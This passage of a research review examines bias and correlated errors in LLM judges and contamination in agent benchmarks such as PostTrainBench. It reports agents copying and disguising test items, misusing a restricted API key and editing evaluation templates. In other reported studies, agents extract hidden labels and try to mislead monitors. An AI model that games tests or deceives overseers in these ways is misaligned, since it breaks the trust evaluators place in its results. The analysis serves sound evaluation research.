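| Qwen 2.5 72B, MMLU | 62.0 | 42.7 | +19.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 35.5 | 35.2 | +0.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, AlpacaEval | 43.5 | 20.6 | +22.9 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47.2 | 70.0 | −22.8 |

On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured effect, but about half of the individual results remained statistically significant. The remaining effect was concentrated in larger models, especially the Qwen 2.5 family, and in tasks such as following instructions and answering general knowledge questions. It almost vanished on mathematics.

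The 89.6% reflects the old measure more than the judges. A judge choosing at random would have scored 50% on that measure, so any sensible control would have removed a lot. The remaining difference of 20 points is large enough to change a ranking. The control can also remove too much. If the substitute answer comes from a model that writes like the judge, a preference for that style will raise both probabilities and cancel out.

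The GPT-4 result stands out because it reverses what Panickssery and colleagues found on the same kind of summaries. But GPT-5, from the same company, decided which summaries were worse. If GPT-5 favors the same kinds of summaries as GPT-4, the GPT-4 summaries it still rated worse would have been unusually bad, which could explain why GPT-4 rejected them.

This criticism does not explain preference leakage, because guessing can't make GPT-4o and Gemini favor opposite sides. Two judges that guessed would each report win rates near 50% for the same answers, and the leakage score would be near zero.

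### Separating deserved from undeserved credit

If people have graded the same answers, an evaluator can estimate self-preference directly. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, fit an equation of roughly this form to each judge's scores:

judge's score = constant + *b* × human score + own-answer bonus + same-family bonus

The constant accounts for any leniency the judge shows to every model, and *b* measures how closely its scores follow human opinion. The own-answer bonus applies only when the judge wrote the answer. In their example, *b* is 0.8 and the bonus is 0.25. If people rate two answers at 0.5, the judge gives 0.40 to the other model's answer and 0.65 to its own, and the extra 0.25 is undeserved.

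The study applied the method to 5,364 answers from nine models, and three trained people graded each answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet inflated the scores of their own answers, two older Claude models barely did, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families. The inflation was small, but it was about the size of the 0.02 gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the leading models.

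The method depends on accurate human scores. If they are noisy, the equation does not fully correct for quality, and part of the credit a good model deserves is counted as a bonus. The method also assumes that people and judges have the same preferences about things like length. However, the main results held when the researchers controlled for length and when they replaced the human scores with scores from judges in other model families.

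Without human scores, an evaluator can still measure a judge's bias toward its own model family by having different judges grade the same answers. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) did this with four families of open models and found an average bias of 6.7 points, although no judge graded its own text. Qwen and Yi each had a bias of 7.6 points. Comparing how much each judge supported its own family and the others would have suggested a bias of 16 points for Qwen and none for Yi, because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. Controlling for familiarity, measured by how predictable the text was to each judge, reduced the family effect by 61%.

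Newer models show the same pattern. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote each one. All eight judges favoured their own answers, ranking them on average 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges ranked them.

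This design avoids two of the problems above. Guessing would pull every answer towards the middle of the ranking and so hurt the models with the best answers, but those models also favoured their own answers. With eight judges, one that promotes its own answer can shift another model's figure by at most 0.14 positions, far less than in the three-model translation study. Showing the judges who had written each answer slightly reduced this self-preference, which again suggests that they respond to the text rather than the author's name.

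### A judge from another company

The obvious remedy is a judge from a different model family. Dietz and colleagues suggest reserving one family for evaluation and keeping it out of every system under test, though they warn that some bias may remain because models learn from overlapping text. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) describes a search project that used one judge for the training labels and another for the final scores. A small model that had learned from a larger one outscored it on NDCG, 0.77 to 0.58. The researchers attribute this to the larger model having picked up the first judge's quirks, which did not improve its scores from the second. They also concede that the separation does not cover the judges' pretraining data.

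An unrelated judge should remove most of the favouritism towards a student or a related model. It helps less with shared errors, because models from different companies often get the same questions wrong in the same way.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. After adjusting for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed about 2 percentage points more often. Accuracy had a larger effect, and more accurate pairs of models shared more of their errors.

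Kim and colleagues then used each company's best model as the answer key for scoring the other models. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the one used as the key, especially those from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones, as the agreement formula predicts when models share errors.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same effect in judges that mark free-text answers without an answer key. Qwen 2.5 72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B's answers correct, but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the small Qwen model was right less often on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41% against 51%). Across nine judges and 39 models, judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, whichever company made the models. The link held for every judge after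 the researchers controlled for accuracy. They also found that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models improved.

Flawed questions may explain some of this agreement. If an answer key is wrong, good models will all give the same correct answer and be marked wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT and Claude models gave the same wrong answers with high confidence, and it lists flawed questions as one possible reason. It tested only 46 questions, too few to determine how much flawed questions contribute.

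A more recent study measured what a change of family achieves. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of open models assess the same true and false claims. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then they both accept this share of the false claims:

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

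Suppose each model accepts 20% of the false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4%. In one set of measurements taken from the models' internal activity, the study found an average correlation of 0.36 within families and 0.26 between them. By the formula, switching to another family would reduce the share of false claims that both models accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. The measured share fell from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second way of reading the internal activity, it rose slightly from 8.4% to 8.9%.

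The differences between individual pairs were far larger, from 0.5% to 29%. An evaluator therefore gains more from choosing an accurate judge than from choosing an unrelated one. Identifying an accurate judge requires some correct answers that did not come from the models.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The evaluator asks both models about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The check gives a lower bound on shared errors, but it misses every case in which both models make the same mistake consistently.

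### Panels of judges

Another remedy is to have several judges vote. If nine judges were each right two-thirds of the time and made independent errors, the majority would be right far more often than any one of them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority label from 100 people counted as correct.

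The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes, where *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

Adding similar judges can't raise the panel's effective number of independent judges above 1/φ, or about 2.6, where φ is the correlation between their errors. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, but would have been right on roughly 94% if the errors had been independent. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, so a unanimous vote is much weaker evidence than it looks.

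Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped. The correlation between judges' errors was about 0.44 within a company and 0.39 between companies, and the pair with the most similar errors was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A panel with one judge per family had only 1.9 effective votes. Having the judges reason step by step made their errors more alike. More elaborate ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the shortfall.

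The best single judge scored 71.8% on this task, about the same as the panel, and beat the panel on two others by 6.5 and 2.5 points. But a team needs human labels to find out which judge is best. Based on Kohli's error rates, the average judge scored 67.5%, so a team without labels that would otherwise pick a judge at random would gain an average of 4.5 points by using the panel. Ambiguous sentences probably also explain some of the correlation. People disagree about them too, although Kohli estimates that ten human votes are equivalent to between four and six independent ones.

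Panels do no better on questions with definite answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time and could outvote the rest. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which covers 67 models, points out that no method of choosing among the models' answers can succeed on a question they all get wrong.

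A panel is more useful against favouritism, because it dilutes each judge's bias, just as mixing questions from several models does. But each model family has to have equal weight. Awuni and colleagues found that 18.5% of their comparisons had a different result when they changed the make-up of a panel from this equal weighting.

### A slang dictionary checked by two DeepSeek models

*Constructing a Regional Slang Lexicon for Electricity Demands* (Chang, Shi and Zang, November 2026) describes an effort to list the dialect words that customers of a power company in Yuxi, in southwest China, use when they report faults. For instance, a phrase that literally means "old fire" describes a severe fault. The researchers extracted candidate terms from 11,177 chat messages. In one version of the method, DeepSeek V4 Flash decided which candidates to accept. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a stronger model from the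 same family, then evaluated the finished lists and judged every term to be dialect, a precision of 100%.

By the definitions above, the selector and the evaluator are related, so they could easily make the same mistakes about the dialect. To address this, the researchers had people label 46 terms. V4 Pro's labels matched theirs perfectly on which terms were dialect and agreed strongly on which concerned electricity (a Cohen's kappa of 0.85).

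This is better practice than relying on the second model alone, but the check is weaker than perfect agreement suggests. Even if the 46 terms were a random sample, an error rate of up to about 6% could still produce no disagreements. Chang and colleagues also describe the agreement on dialect as degenerate, presumably because nearly all the terms had the same label. If so, the check shows that V4 Pro accepts real dialect words but hardly tests whether it would reject a false one.

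The paper leaves evaluation by another company's model to future work. More human labels would probably be more informative than that, especially on a sample that includes terms known to be wrong. Each finished list has only 25 to 33 dialect terms, so a speaker of the dialect could also check every entry.

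## PostTrainBench: agents that train models on the test data

An AI agent that can search the web, write code and train other models has many ways to contaminate a test. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) let agents do all three, told them not to train on the test data, and then audited their work.

PostTrainBench tests agents on post-training, the stage in which developers turn a base model into a useful assistant. An agent receives a base model, the name of a benchmark, one H100 graphics processor, internet access and ten hours. It gets no starter code or training data and may use almost any method. But it may not train on the benchmark's test data, change the evaluation script, or submit a model that it didn't train from the one provided. The four base models have 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. The seven benchmarks include GSM8K, HumanEval, GPQA, the 30 competition problems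 of AIME 2025, and BFCL, which tests whether a model can call a given function with exactly the right arguments.

Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with a weighted average of 23.2% over the 28 pairs of model and benchmark. The base models averaged 7.5% before training, and the versions that their own developers had post-trained averaged 51.1%. Much of an agent's gain can come from teaching the model to answer in the expected format. The base models scored only 8.5% on GPQA, where guessing would give 25%, and a change of prompt that included a few worked examples was enough to raise their overall average to 18.1%. (The abstract of the conference version of *PostTrainBench* puts the best agent at 27.9%.)

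### Practising on the final test

An agent can run the final test while it is working, although Rank and colleagues call that test held-out. The instructions allow the agent to "query the benchmark via the evaluate.py script" and suggest using only some of the questions at a time for speed. The test is therefore a tuning set by this report's definitions, even if the agent follows every rule.

In one published run, Claude Opus 4.5 was training Gemma 3 4B for HumanEval. It scored two trained versions on 150 of the benchmark's 164 problems, got 28.7% and then 37.3%, and submitted the second. Rank and colleagues report the run's result as 37.3%, the score the agent had already seen.

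Opus 4.6 wrote three to eight or more versions of its training script for a typical task. If five trained versions could each solve 30% of problems like HumanEval's and made independent errors, the highest-scoring one would get about 34% on the test. Chance affects scores more on AIME 2025, which has only 30 questions, so the highest-scoring of five versions with a true accuracy of 5% would get about 10%. AIME also has the largest weight of the seven benchmarks, about 23% of the overall average.

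The real effect is probably smaller. Versions of one model make similar mistakes, and the organisers rerun the submitted model, which removes any luck in how it sampled its answers. Rerunning it does not remove luck in which questions the test contains. None of this could explain a rise from 7.5% to 23.2%, but only 1.6 points separate the top two agents.

Access to the questions is a bigger problem than access to the score, because the agent can look up which questions its model got wrong and use them to decide what to train on next. The auditor's instructions explicitly allow agents to view test questions, as long as they don't use them in training. The organisers could have supplied separate practice questions, such as AIME problems from earlier years, and kept the final test hidden from the agents.

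### Four routes to the test data

A language model audited the code from each run. Among the agents added in the latest round, it raised 23 contamination flags against five. Opus 4.6 had 12 flags in 84 runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came second in the ranking, was the only one with none. Rank and colleagues describe four routes by which the agents brought the test into training:

1. Loading the test set. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions and repeated them ten times. A comment in its code gave the purpose as "to overfit to GPQA".
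2. Copying test items into supposedly synthetic data. Opus 4.6 wrote two BFCL questions and their correct answers into a script, under a comment identifying them as exact copies of samples 69 and 70.
3. Writing data to fit observed failures. Opus 4.6 went through the BFCL questions that its model had failed, by number, and generated training examples aimed at those errors.
4. Using a public dataset that contains test items. Opus 4.6 trained on CodeFeedback-Filtered-Instruction, which includes problems derived from HumanEval.

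The third route is the hardest to judge because the rule forbids training on the test's questions or answers, and newly written examples may contain neither. A developer who notices that a model mishandles dates and adds more examples with dates is doing ordinary work. But an agent that writes an example for each question the model got wrong comes close to rewording the test, and Yang and colleagues showed that training on reworded questions can raise a score to almost 100%.

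Even a careful developer can miss contamination by the fourth route. In the HumanEval run described above, Opus 4.5 wrote a filter to remove test problems from its training data. The filter searched for more than 70 function names, but unless the list was much longer than that, it covered fewer than half of the problems. The filter would also have missed any copy with a renamed function.

Professional teams have the same difficulty. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two Nvidia models, describes how the team checked post-training data against 30 benchmarks and removed 20,671 samples. These were only about 0.09% of the data, but they matched 1,808 questions from 22 of the benchmarks. The team adds that leaked questions can make the final model worse, because developers use the same benchmarks to choose between versions during training.

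Eight of Opus 4.6's 12 flags were for HumanEval, on which it made only 12 runs (three for each base model). If each flag belongs to a different run, the auditor flagged two-thirds of its HumanEval runs and 4 of its 72 other runs. The overall rate of 14% is therefore a poor predictor of what Opus will do on any particular benchmark.

None of the 12 flags involved the base model SmolLM3. Rank and colleagues suggest that agents may contaminate selectively, depending on how trainable a model seems. The evidence for this is thin, because if the flags had fallen on runs at random, one of the four base models would have had none about one time in ten.

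### Test data published under the name "train"

On Hugging Face, BFCL's evaluation questions are in a subset called "train". An agent that trusts the name will accidentally train on the test questions. GPT-5.1 Codex Max often did this. In 12 ten-hour runs on BFCL, it contaminated the training data for three of the four base models. These cases come from an earlier round and are not included in the 23 flags.

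A comment that lists the numbers of the copied test questions is much harder to explain as a mistake. In another case, Opus 4.6 added "_custom" to the names of functions copied from HumanEval and left their logic, descriptions and tests unchanged. Rank and colleagues interpret this as an attempt to hide the copying.

Two of the benchmarks, on creative writing and health advice, use GPT-5 mini as a judge, so the agents get a key for OpenAI's models, which they may use only for evaluation. GPT-5.1 Codex Max acknowledged this restriction two and a half hours into training a model for creative writing. About four and a half hours later, after several failed attempts, it used the key to have GPT-4o mini write training examples. Rank and colleagues think the agent could probably no longer see the restriction in its context. The model was then being trained on one OpenAI model's output and would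 be judged by another, an arrangement that can cause preference leakage.

A score is invalid whether or not the agent knew it was using test data, but the agent's intent matters if the audit is used as evidence about the agents' honesty. The auditor decides only whether the code uses test data, so the 23 flags may include innocent mistakes as well as deliberate violations.

The BFCL problem also casts some doubt on the paper's most impressive result. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma 3 4B to 89% on BFCL, compared with 67% for Google's own post-trained version. The BFCL problem involved the same agent, and Rank and colleagues don't name the three base models affected, so Gemma 3 4B may be one of them. The 89% run presumably passed the audit, because a flagged run would have received the base model's score, so the result is only as reliable as the auditor.

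### Do stronger agents break the rules more?

Rank and colleagues note that the best agent also broke the rules most often. They see a correlation between capability and rule-breaking, and argue that stronger agents are better at finding ways to exploit a test. They say this was not a case of weaker models "cutting corners out of desperation".

The results don't support a general correlation between score and flags. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 21.6%, nearly as much as Opus 4.6, and had no flags in any run. GPT-5.3 Codex, whose better version came seventh, had one substantive flag. The raw count also makes Opus look worse than its rivals because the leading agents ran three times on each task, while most of the others ran once. Kimi K2.5 ranked 15th and had only 28 runs, but it broke the rules on four benchmarks. If that means at least four flagged runs, its rate was at least as high as Opus's 14%.

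One of Kimi's violations looks very much like a last resort. After several failed attempts to train Qwen3 1.7B, it submitted the version that Qwen's developers had already post-trained, and wrote in the script that its own attempts had "produced garbage output".

A narrower claim is that stronger agents cheat in ways that are harder to detect. Opus's renamed functions and its use of individual BFCL failures are examples, but Kimi similarly extracted the themes and marking criteria from the health benchmark's files and wrote training data to match. With so few agents, differences between companies' training methods could easily matter more than capability. A better test would compare successive models from one company, with the same number of runs and the same auditor.

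### A model as auditor

The auditor is an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex. It reads the code from a run and decides whether the audited agent trained its model on test data or used a forbidden model. If it finds a violation, the organisers replace the run's score with that of the untrained base model.

If the auditor misses even one contaminated run, the ranking can be distorted. MiniMax M2.5, with one run per task, came 17th with an average of 9.5%. Suppose the auditor had missed a run in which MiniMax trained a model on GPQA and that model scored 90%. MiniMax's average would have risen by about 4.6 points, enough to put it in 13th place. For an agent with three runs per task, the rise would be about 1.5 points, which is nearly the gap between first and second place.

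False alarms are also a problem because each one discards the result of an honest run. The auditor is instructed to treat unclear cases of overlap as forbidden, which makes false alarms more likely. However, it flagged none of Gemini's 84 runs, which would be unlikely if it wrongly flagged more than about 3.5% of clean runs. Even at that rate, only about three of Opus's 12 flags would be false, so most of them are probably real.

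We can't tell from Gemini's record how many violations the auditor misses. Rank and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss violations or flag runs that had none, but they give no error rates. There are two reasons to expect misses. In several of the published examples, the agent described what it was doing in comments, and an agent that left them out would be harder to catch. The auditor is also closely related to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, the agent that kept mistaking BFCL's test data for training data, so it could make the same mistake.

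Some tricks fall outside the auditor's two questions. The evaluation script puts each test question into a template that depends on the type of model. In one run, Gemini 3 Pro trained SmolLM3 with a different template, then relabelled it as a Qwen model so that the script would use that template. It mentioned this in its final message. According to the changelog on the *PostTrainBench* website, the organisers reran affected runs for five agents in March 2026 because agents had edited the template. In an earlier version with simpler instructions, one agent changed the evaluation software to raise its score.

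The organisers could measure the auditor's miss rate by inserting test items into clean training scripts, some copied and some reworded or renamed, and counting how many it found. The Nemotron team tested its own data check with artificial contamination like this. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) tests whether agents copy answers they find during a test. It compares an agent's results when it has access to the correct value with its results when it has access to a matched wrong one. If the results follow the wrong value too, the agent is copying. Organisers could adapt this by leaving a copy of the test with some wrong answers where agents might find it, then checking whether the trained models repeat the wrong answers.

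Examining the trained model is not a reliable substitute for examining the code. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tried existing detection methods on specialised models, including medical ones and a family built for Polish. On the Polish models, one method often missed data that the developers had used for fine-tuning and raised false alarms on another dataset.

*MMPostTrainBench* (2026), a similar benchmark for models that handle more than text, keeps more detailed records. Its audits record separately what material an agent could have reached, what it is known to have opened, and whether there is evidence that it used the material in a forbidden way. These distinctions would help separate a careless setup from a violation. But the reported audit covers only one run per benchmark for each agent configuration, while the scores are averages of three runs.

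Resetting a score also doesn't deter agents, since their instructions don't mention an auditor or a penalty. *To Train or To Game*, a commentary on the benchmark, calls the resets "an after-the-fact correction" and blames the rule-breaking on a design in which the easiest way to improve is often illegitimate. This criticism of the setup is fair, but it doesn't explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro had no flags under the same conditions.

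### Hiding the labels

Anthropic has run two experiments that hid more of the test. In the first, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) gave nine agents based on Opus 4.6 an open research problem. The agents had to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one, and get as close as possible to the performance the strong model would reach with correct labels. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than the weaker one, and a score of 1 means it does as well as it would with correct labels. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days.

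The researchers had removed all correct labels for the training and test cases from the agents' workspace, so the agents had none to load or copy. But the agents could submit predictions to a remote server and get a score as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively made their test set a validation set. In an extreme case, an agent trained many copies of a model from different random starting points, kept the one that scored best on the test, and used it to train the next generation.

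Agents also recovered hidden labels from the scores. On a test with two possible answers, changing a single prediction reveals the correct label, because the score goes up if the new answer is right and down if it is wrong. The agents did this for the five cases their models were least certain about. The Ladder's minimum margin would have blocked this simple version of the attack. Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions worked only if the limit was extremely strict, at around ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work.

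Other shortcuts needed no feedback from the server. On mathematics problems, agents found that the most common answer was often correct. On programming problems, they ran the code to see whether it worked, which gave them the labels without using the weak model.

The researchers then applied two of the agents' methods to new kinds of data, allowing changes only to settings. The best method, developed on judgments of chat answers, also worked for mathematics and programming, while the other worked only for mathematics. The researchers also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, and the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. Part of the 0.97 was therefore real progress, but the figure doesn't measure how much the methods would help elsewhere.

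*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) uses a stricter design than PostTrainBench. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 trained small models to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. The agents knew the names of the three to five benchmarks they had to improve on, but never saw the test examples. A separate program scored the models they submitted. A monitor read the code before each training run and could reject it, and any later change to the code required new approval. PostTrainBench's auditor, by contrast, looks at a run only after it has finished.

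After the runs, another monitor read the agents' full records, including their written reasoning. It found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, the agent built training data that imitated a benchmark's format while trying to get past the monitor, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer. Some cases fall into more than one group. Only one of the 39, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three on its leaderboard.

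The 2.4% is not comparable with Opus 4.6's 14% on PostTrainBench. The model, the task and the definition of cheating all differ, and each method took about 30 minutes to train, while a PostTrainBench run could last ten hours. The monitor was the same model as the agents. Anthropic believes the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal its intentions in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

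The main evidence that the methods work is independent of the monitor. For each of the ten behaviours, Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark by having the operating system block access to it. In all ten cases, the method that scored best on the visible benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the hidden one. The researchers then used the hidden benchmarks to choose which leading methods to examine further, so they tested the chosen methods separately with Petri, an automated tool that puts a model through simulated conversations. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model in almost every comparison.

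The scores on the visible benchmarks are still too high, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because each winner was the best of about 150 methods. They also found that when agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to others. In PostTrainBench, an agent always optimises for a single benchmark. Even if GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 89% on BFCL without contamination, the model it trained may be no better than Google's at calling functions that BFCL doesn't test.

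## Coding assistants that write both the program and its tests

Programmers check code with unit tests, each of which runs one part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A coding assistant can write a program and its tests in the same session. If it misinterprets the task, the same mistake can appear in both, and the tests will pass even though the program is wrong.

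Suppose the refund company asks an assistant for a function that decides whether a customer can still return an item. The company accepts returns for up to 30 days after delivery, but the assistant counts from the date of the order. It then writes a test in which a customer orders on 1 March, receives the item on 10 March and asks to return it on 5 April. The test expects a refusal, because 35 days have passed since the order. The function does refuse, so the test passes. But the item arrived only 26 days earlier, so the function should have accepted the return.

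The expected result in a unit test serves the same purpose as the label on a support ticket, and here the assistant wrote both the function and the expected result. More tests from the same assistant won't reveal the mistake if they all count from the order date. High code coverage, the share of the program that the tests run, won't reveal it either, because two or three tests can run every line of such a short function.

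A test that passes on faulty code isn't necessarily wrong. If the item had arrived on the day of the order, the correct function and the faulty one would have given the same answer. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) reports that most tests that pass on faulty code also pass on the corrected version. An earlier study had counted every test that passed on faulty code as a case where the fault misled the model, which exaggerated how often models write wrong expectations into tests.

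### Tests that record what the code does

The assistant in the example may have misread the rule twice, or misread it once and then copied the function's behaviour into the test. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured how seeing the code first affects the tests a model writes. Five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, wrote ten solutions to each task in three programming benchmarks, and solutions that gave wrong answers were kept. The models then wrote tests, either from the task description alone or after seeing the faulty code. Tests written from the description alone caught 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written after seeing the code. Asking the models to reason step by step made no difference.

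The tests missed three-quarters of the faults even when the model had not seen the code. The researchers had chosen faults that were hard to catch. They dropped any solution that failed more than half of the benchmark's own tests, then picked the one that failed the fewest for each task, so the detection rate for ordinary bugs is probably higher. But the faults were the models' own, and a model that misread a description when it wrote the code may have misread it again when it wrote the tests. The two percentages don't separate these repeated misreadings from tests that never triggered the fault.

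*Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) also found that the checks models write tend to capture what a program does rather than what it should do. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) gives a Java example in which faulty code compares text stored in two different kinds of object and always finds them unequal. The generated test treats that result as correct.

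Recording a program's current behaviour can still be useful. Older test generators such as EvoSuite do it by design, so that programmers notice when a later change alters the behaviour. This works well if the original code was correct, but it can't show that it was. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) points out that developers usually judge test generators by whether the tests pass and how much of the changed code they cover. A test with a wrong expectation does well on both measures, because it runs the faulty code and expects the output that code produces.

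### Whether an agent's own tests help it

Many agents also write tests while they fix bugs. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found no clear link between writing tests and solving tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 74.4% of the tasks and wrote test files for 83.6%. GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% but wrote test files for only 2.4%, while Kimi K2 Thinking solved 63.4% and wrote test files for 97.6%.

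These models differ in many other ways, so the researchers reran four models with prompts that encouraged or discouraged test files. The number of solved tasks changed by at most 13 out of 500 for any model, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

This doesn't mean testing is useless. An agent that wrote no test files could still run the project's existing tests or try out its code on the command line. The agents' test files contained more commands that print values than checks against an expected result, so the agents seem to have used them largely to see what the program was doing. Models had also memorised some of the fixes in SWE-bench Verified, so tests could help less there than on new tasks.

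*REAgent* (2026), which describes a system that works from explicit requirements, reports that even imperfect tests can substantially improve the fixes. The researchers measured the quality of these tests by checking whether each one reproduced the original bug and then passed on the official fix. A developer can't make that check on a new bug, because no official fix exists yet. The two studies' findings would be consistent if tests help more when their expectations come from a written requirement, but neither study tested this.

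A model that builds a whole system can also write the benchmark for it. In *AppSci-Bench*, Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) had models build agents for business tasks such as checking invoices and rebooking flights. Each model could question a simulated customer about the requirements, build the agent, write an internal benchmark and use it to improve the agent. The researchers then scored the finished agent on cases the model had never seen.

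In 86 of 132 builds, the agent got a nearly perfect score on the internal benchmark. In 26 of them, it scored at least 99% on the first attempt, which left almost nothing to improve. The median internal benchmark had only 7.5 cases, so if each case is marked right or wrong, one case changes the score by about 13 percentage points.

Across 13 builds by Claude Opus 4.8, the score on the model's own benchmark rose by an average of 16.9 points, but the held-out score rose by only 3.2. That benchmark indicated the direction of a change better than its size. Both scores moved in 11 of the 24 steps, and in 10 of those they moved the same way. In another 6 steps, the score on the model's own benchmark rose while the held-out score stayed the same.

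It isn't clear whether the internal benchmarks improved the final agents. With the researchers' own software, Claude Opus 5 scored 44.7% with the benchmark step and 55.7% without it. In Anthropic's Claude Code, it scored 59.1% with the step and 51.7% without it. These scores use the worst of three builds for each case, and a build that delivers nothing usable counts as zero, so one failed build can change the result a lot.

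### Five phrases that matched only test questions

A separate test is no protection if part of it ends up in the program. Lee (2026) discloses such a leak in *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy*. Lee, an independent researcher, built QueryProof, an agent that answers business questions by querying a database. Lee also built a benchmark of 400 questions, with 240 for development, 80 for validation and 80 for the final test. Some of the questions are ambiguous, and the right response is to ask which meaning is intended. "Customers", for instance, could mean everyone who has registered or only those who have bought something. QueryProof recognises ambiguous questions using rules that rely partly on a list of synonyms.

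Lee discovered the leak while checking the labels. After a delay, Lee relabelled 50 questions without looking at the original labels, and gave four of them a different label. While investigating those four, Lee noticed that five phrases in the synonym list appeared in none of the 320 development and validation questions and nowhere in the agent's business definitions. The phrases matched 16 test questions, which were all the ambiguous ones in the test. Lee concludes that the phrases can only have come from the test.

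Lee removed the phrases before running any model on the test, and confirmed that the list still gave the same output as before on every development and validation question. An automatic check now fails if the list contains a phrase that matches only test questions. Lee also predicted in writing that QueryProof would no longer recognise the ambiguous test questions and would score lower on the test than in validation.

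The score fell from 73.8% to 53.7%, but the overall drop is weak evidence about the phrases because the test questions were probably harder for other reasons. Five of the six systems in the comparison scored lower on the test, and the score of a larger model that never used the synonym list fell almost as far, from 47.5% to 30.0%.

The 16 ambiguous questions, of which QueryProof handled four correctly, are more informative. If the five phrases had let it handle all 16, and nothing else had changed, it would have scored about 69% on the whole test, only 5 points below its validation score. The phrases could therefore have made the system appear to work almost as well on new questions as on the ones used to build it.

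The phrases showed that test content had influenced development, and deleting them did not undo the contamination. That content could also have influenced which kinds of question to plan for or which rules to build, and nobody can identify and reverse all of those decisions. Lee therefore describes the result as "a single frozen evaluation with disclosed prior exposure". Some exposure was unavoidable because the same person designed the questions, labels, rules and scoring program. A clean estimate would need new questions from somebody else.

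The paper describes the synonym list as hand-authored and mentions no coding assistant. The only automated help it reports with the benchmark is a review of the labels. Lee directed that review and accepted its decisions. But an assistant could easily cause the same leak if a developer asked it to extend a synonym list and the test file was in the same folder.

The automatic check would catch such a phrase whoever wrote it. It would miss a phrase that also matched even one development question, or a general rule that somebody chose after reading the test.

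### What automated research systems do with test scores

Some systems now run a machine learning study from the idea to the finished paper. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for four faults in two of these systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. The researchers invented a task that the underlying models could not have seen in training, in which the systems had to work out a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting sequences of coloured shapes.

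| Possible fault | Agent Laboratory | The AI Scientist v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy datasets | No, but chose the first four on the list in 82% of cases | 47% of choices came from the easiest fifth when it saw earlier best scores, 18% when it didn't |
| Training on test data | Not found in 20 runs, but 2 runs used altered or invented data | Not found in 20 runs, but 5 runs used altered or invented data |
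| Reporting only the more flattering measure | No evidence, but the choice depended on the order of the list | No evidence, but it often replaced the requested measures |
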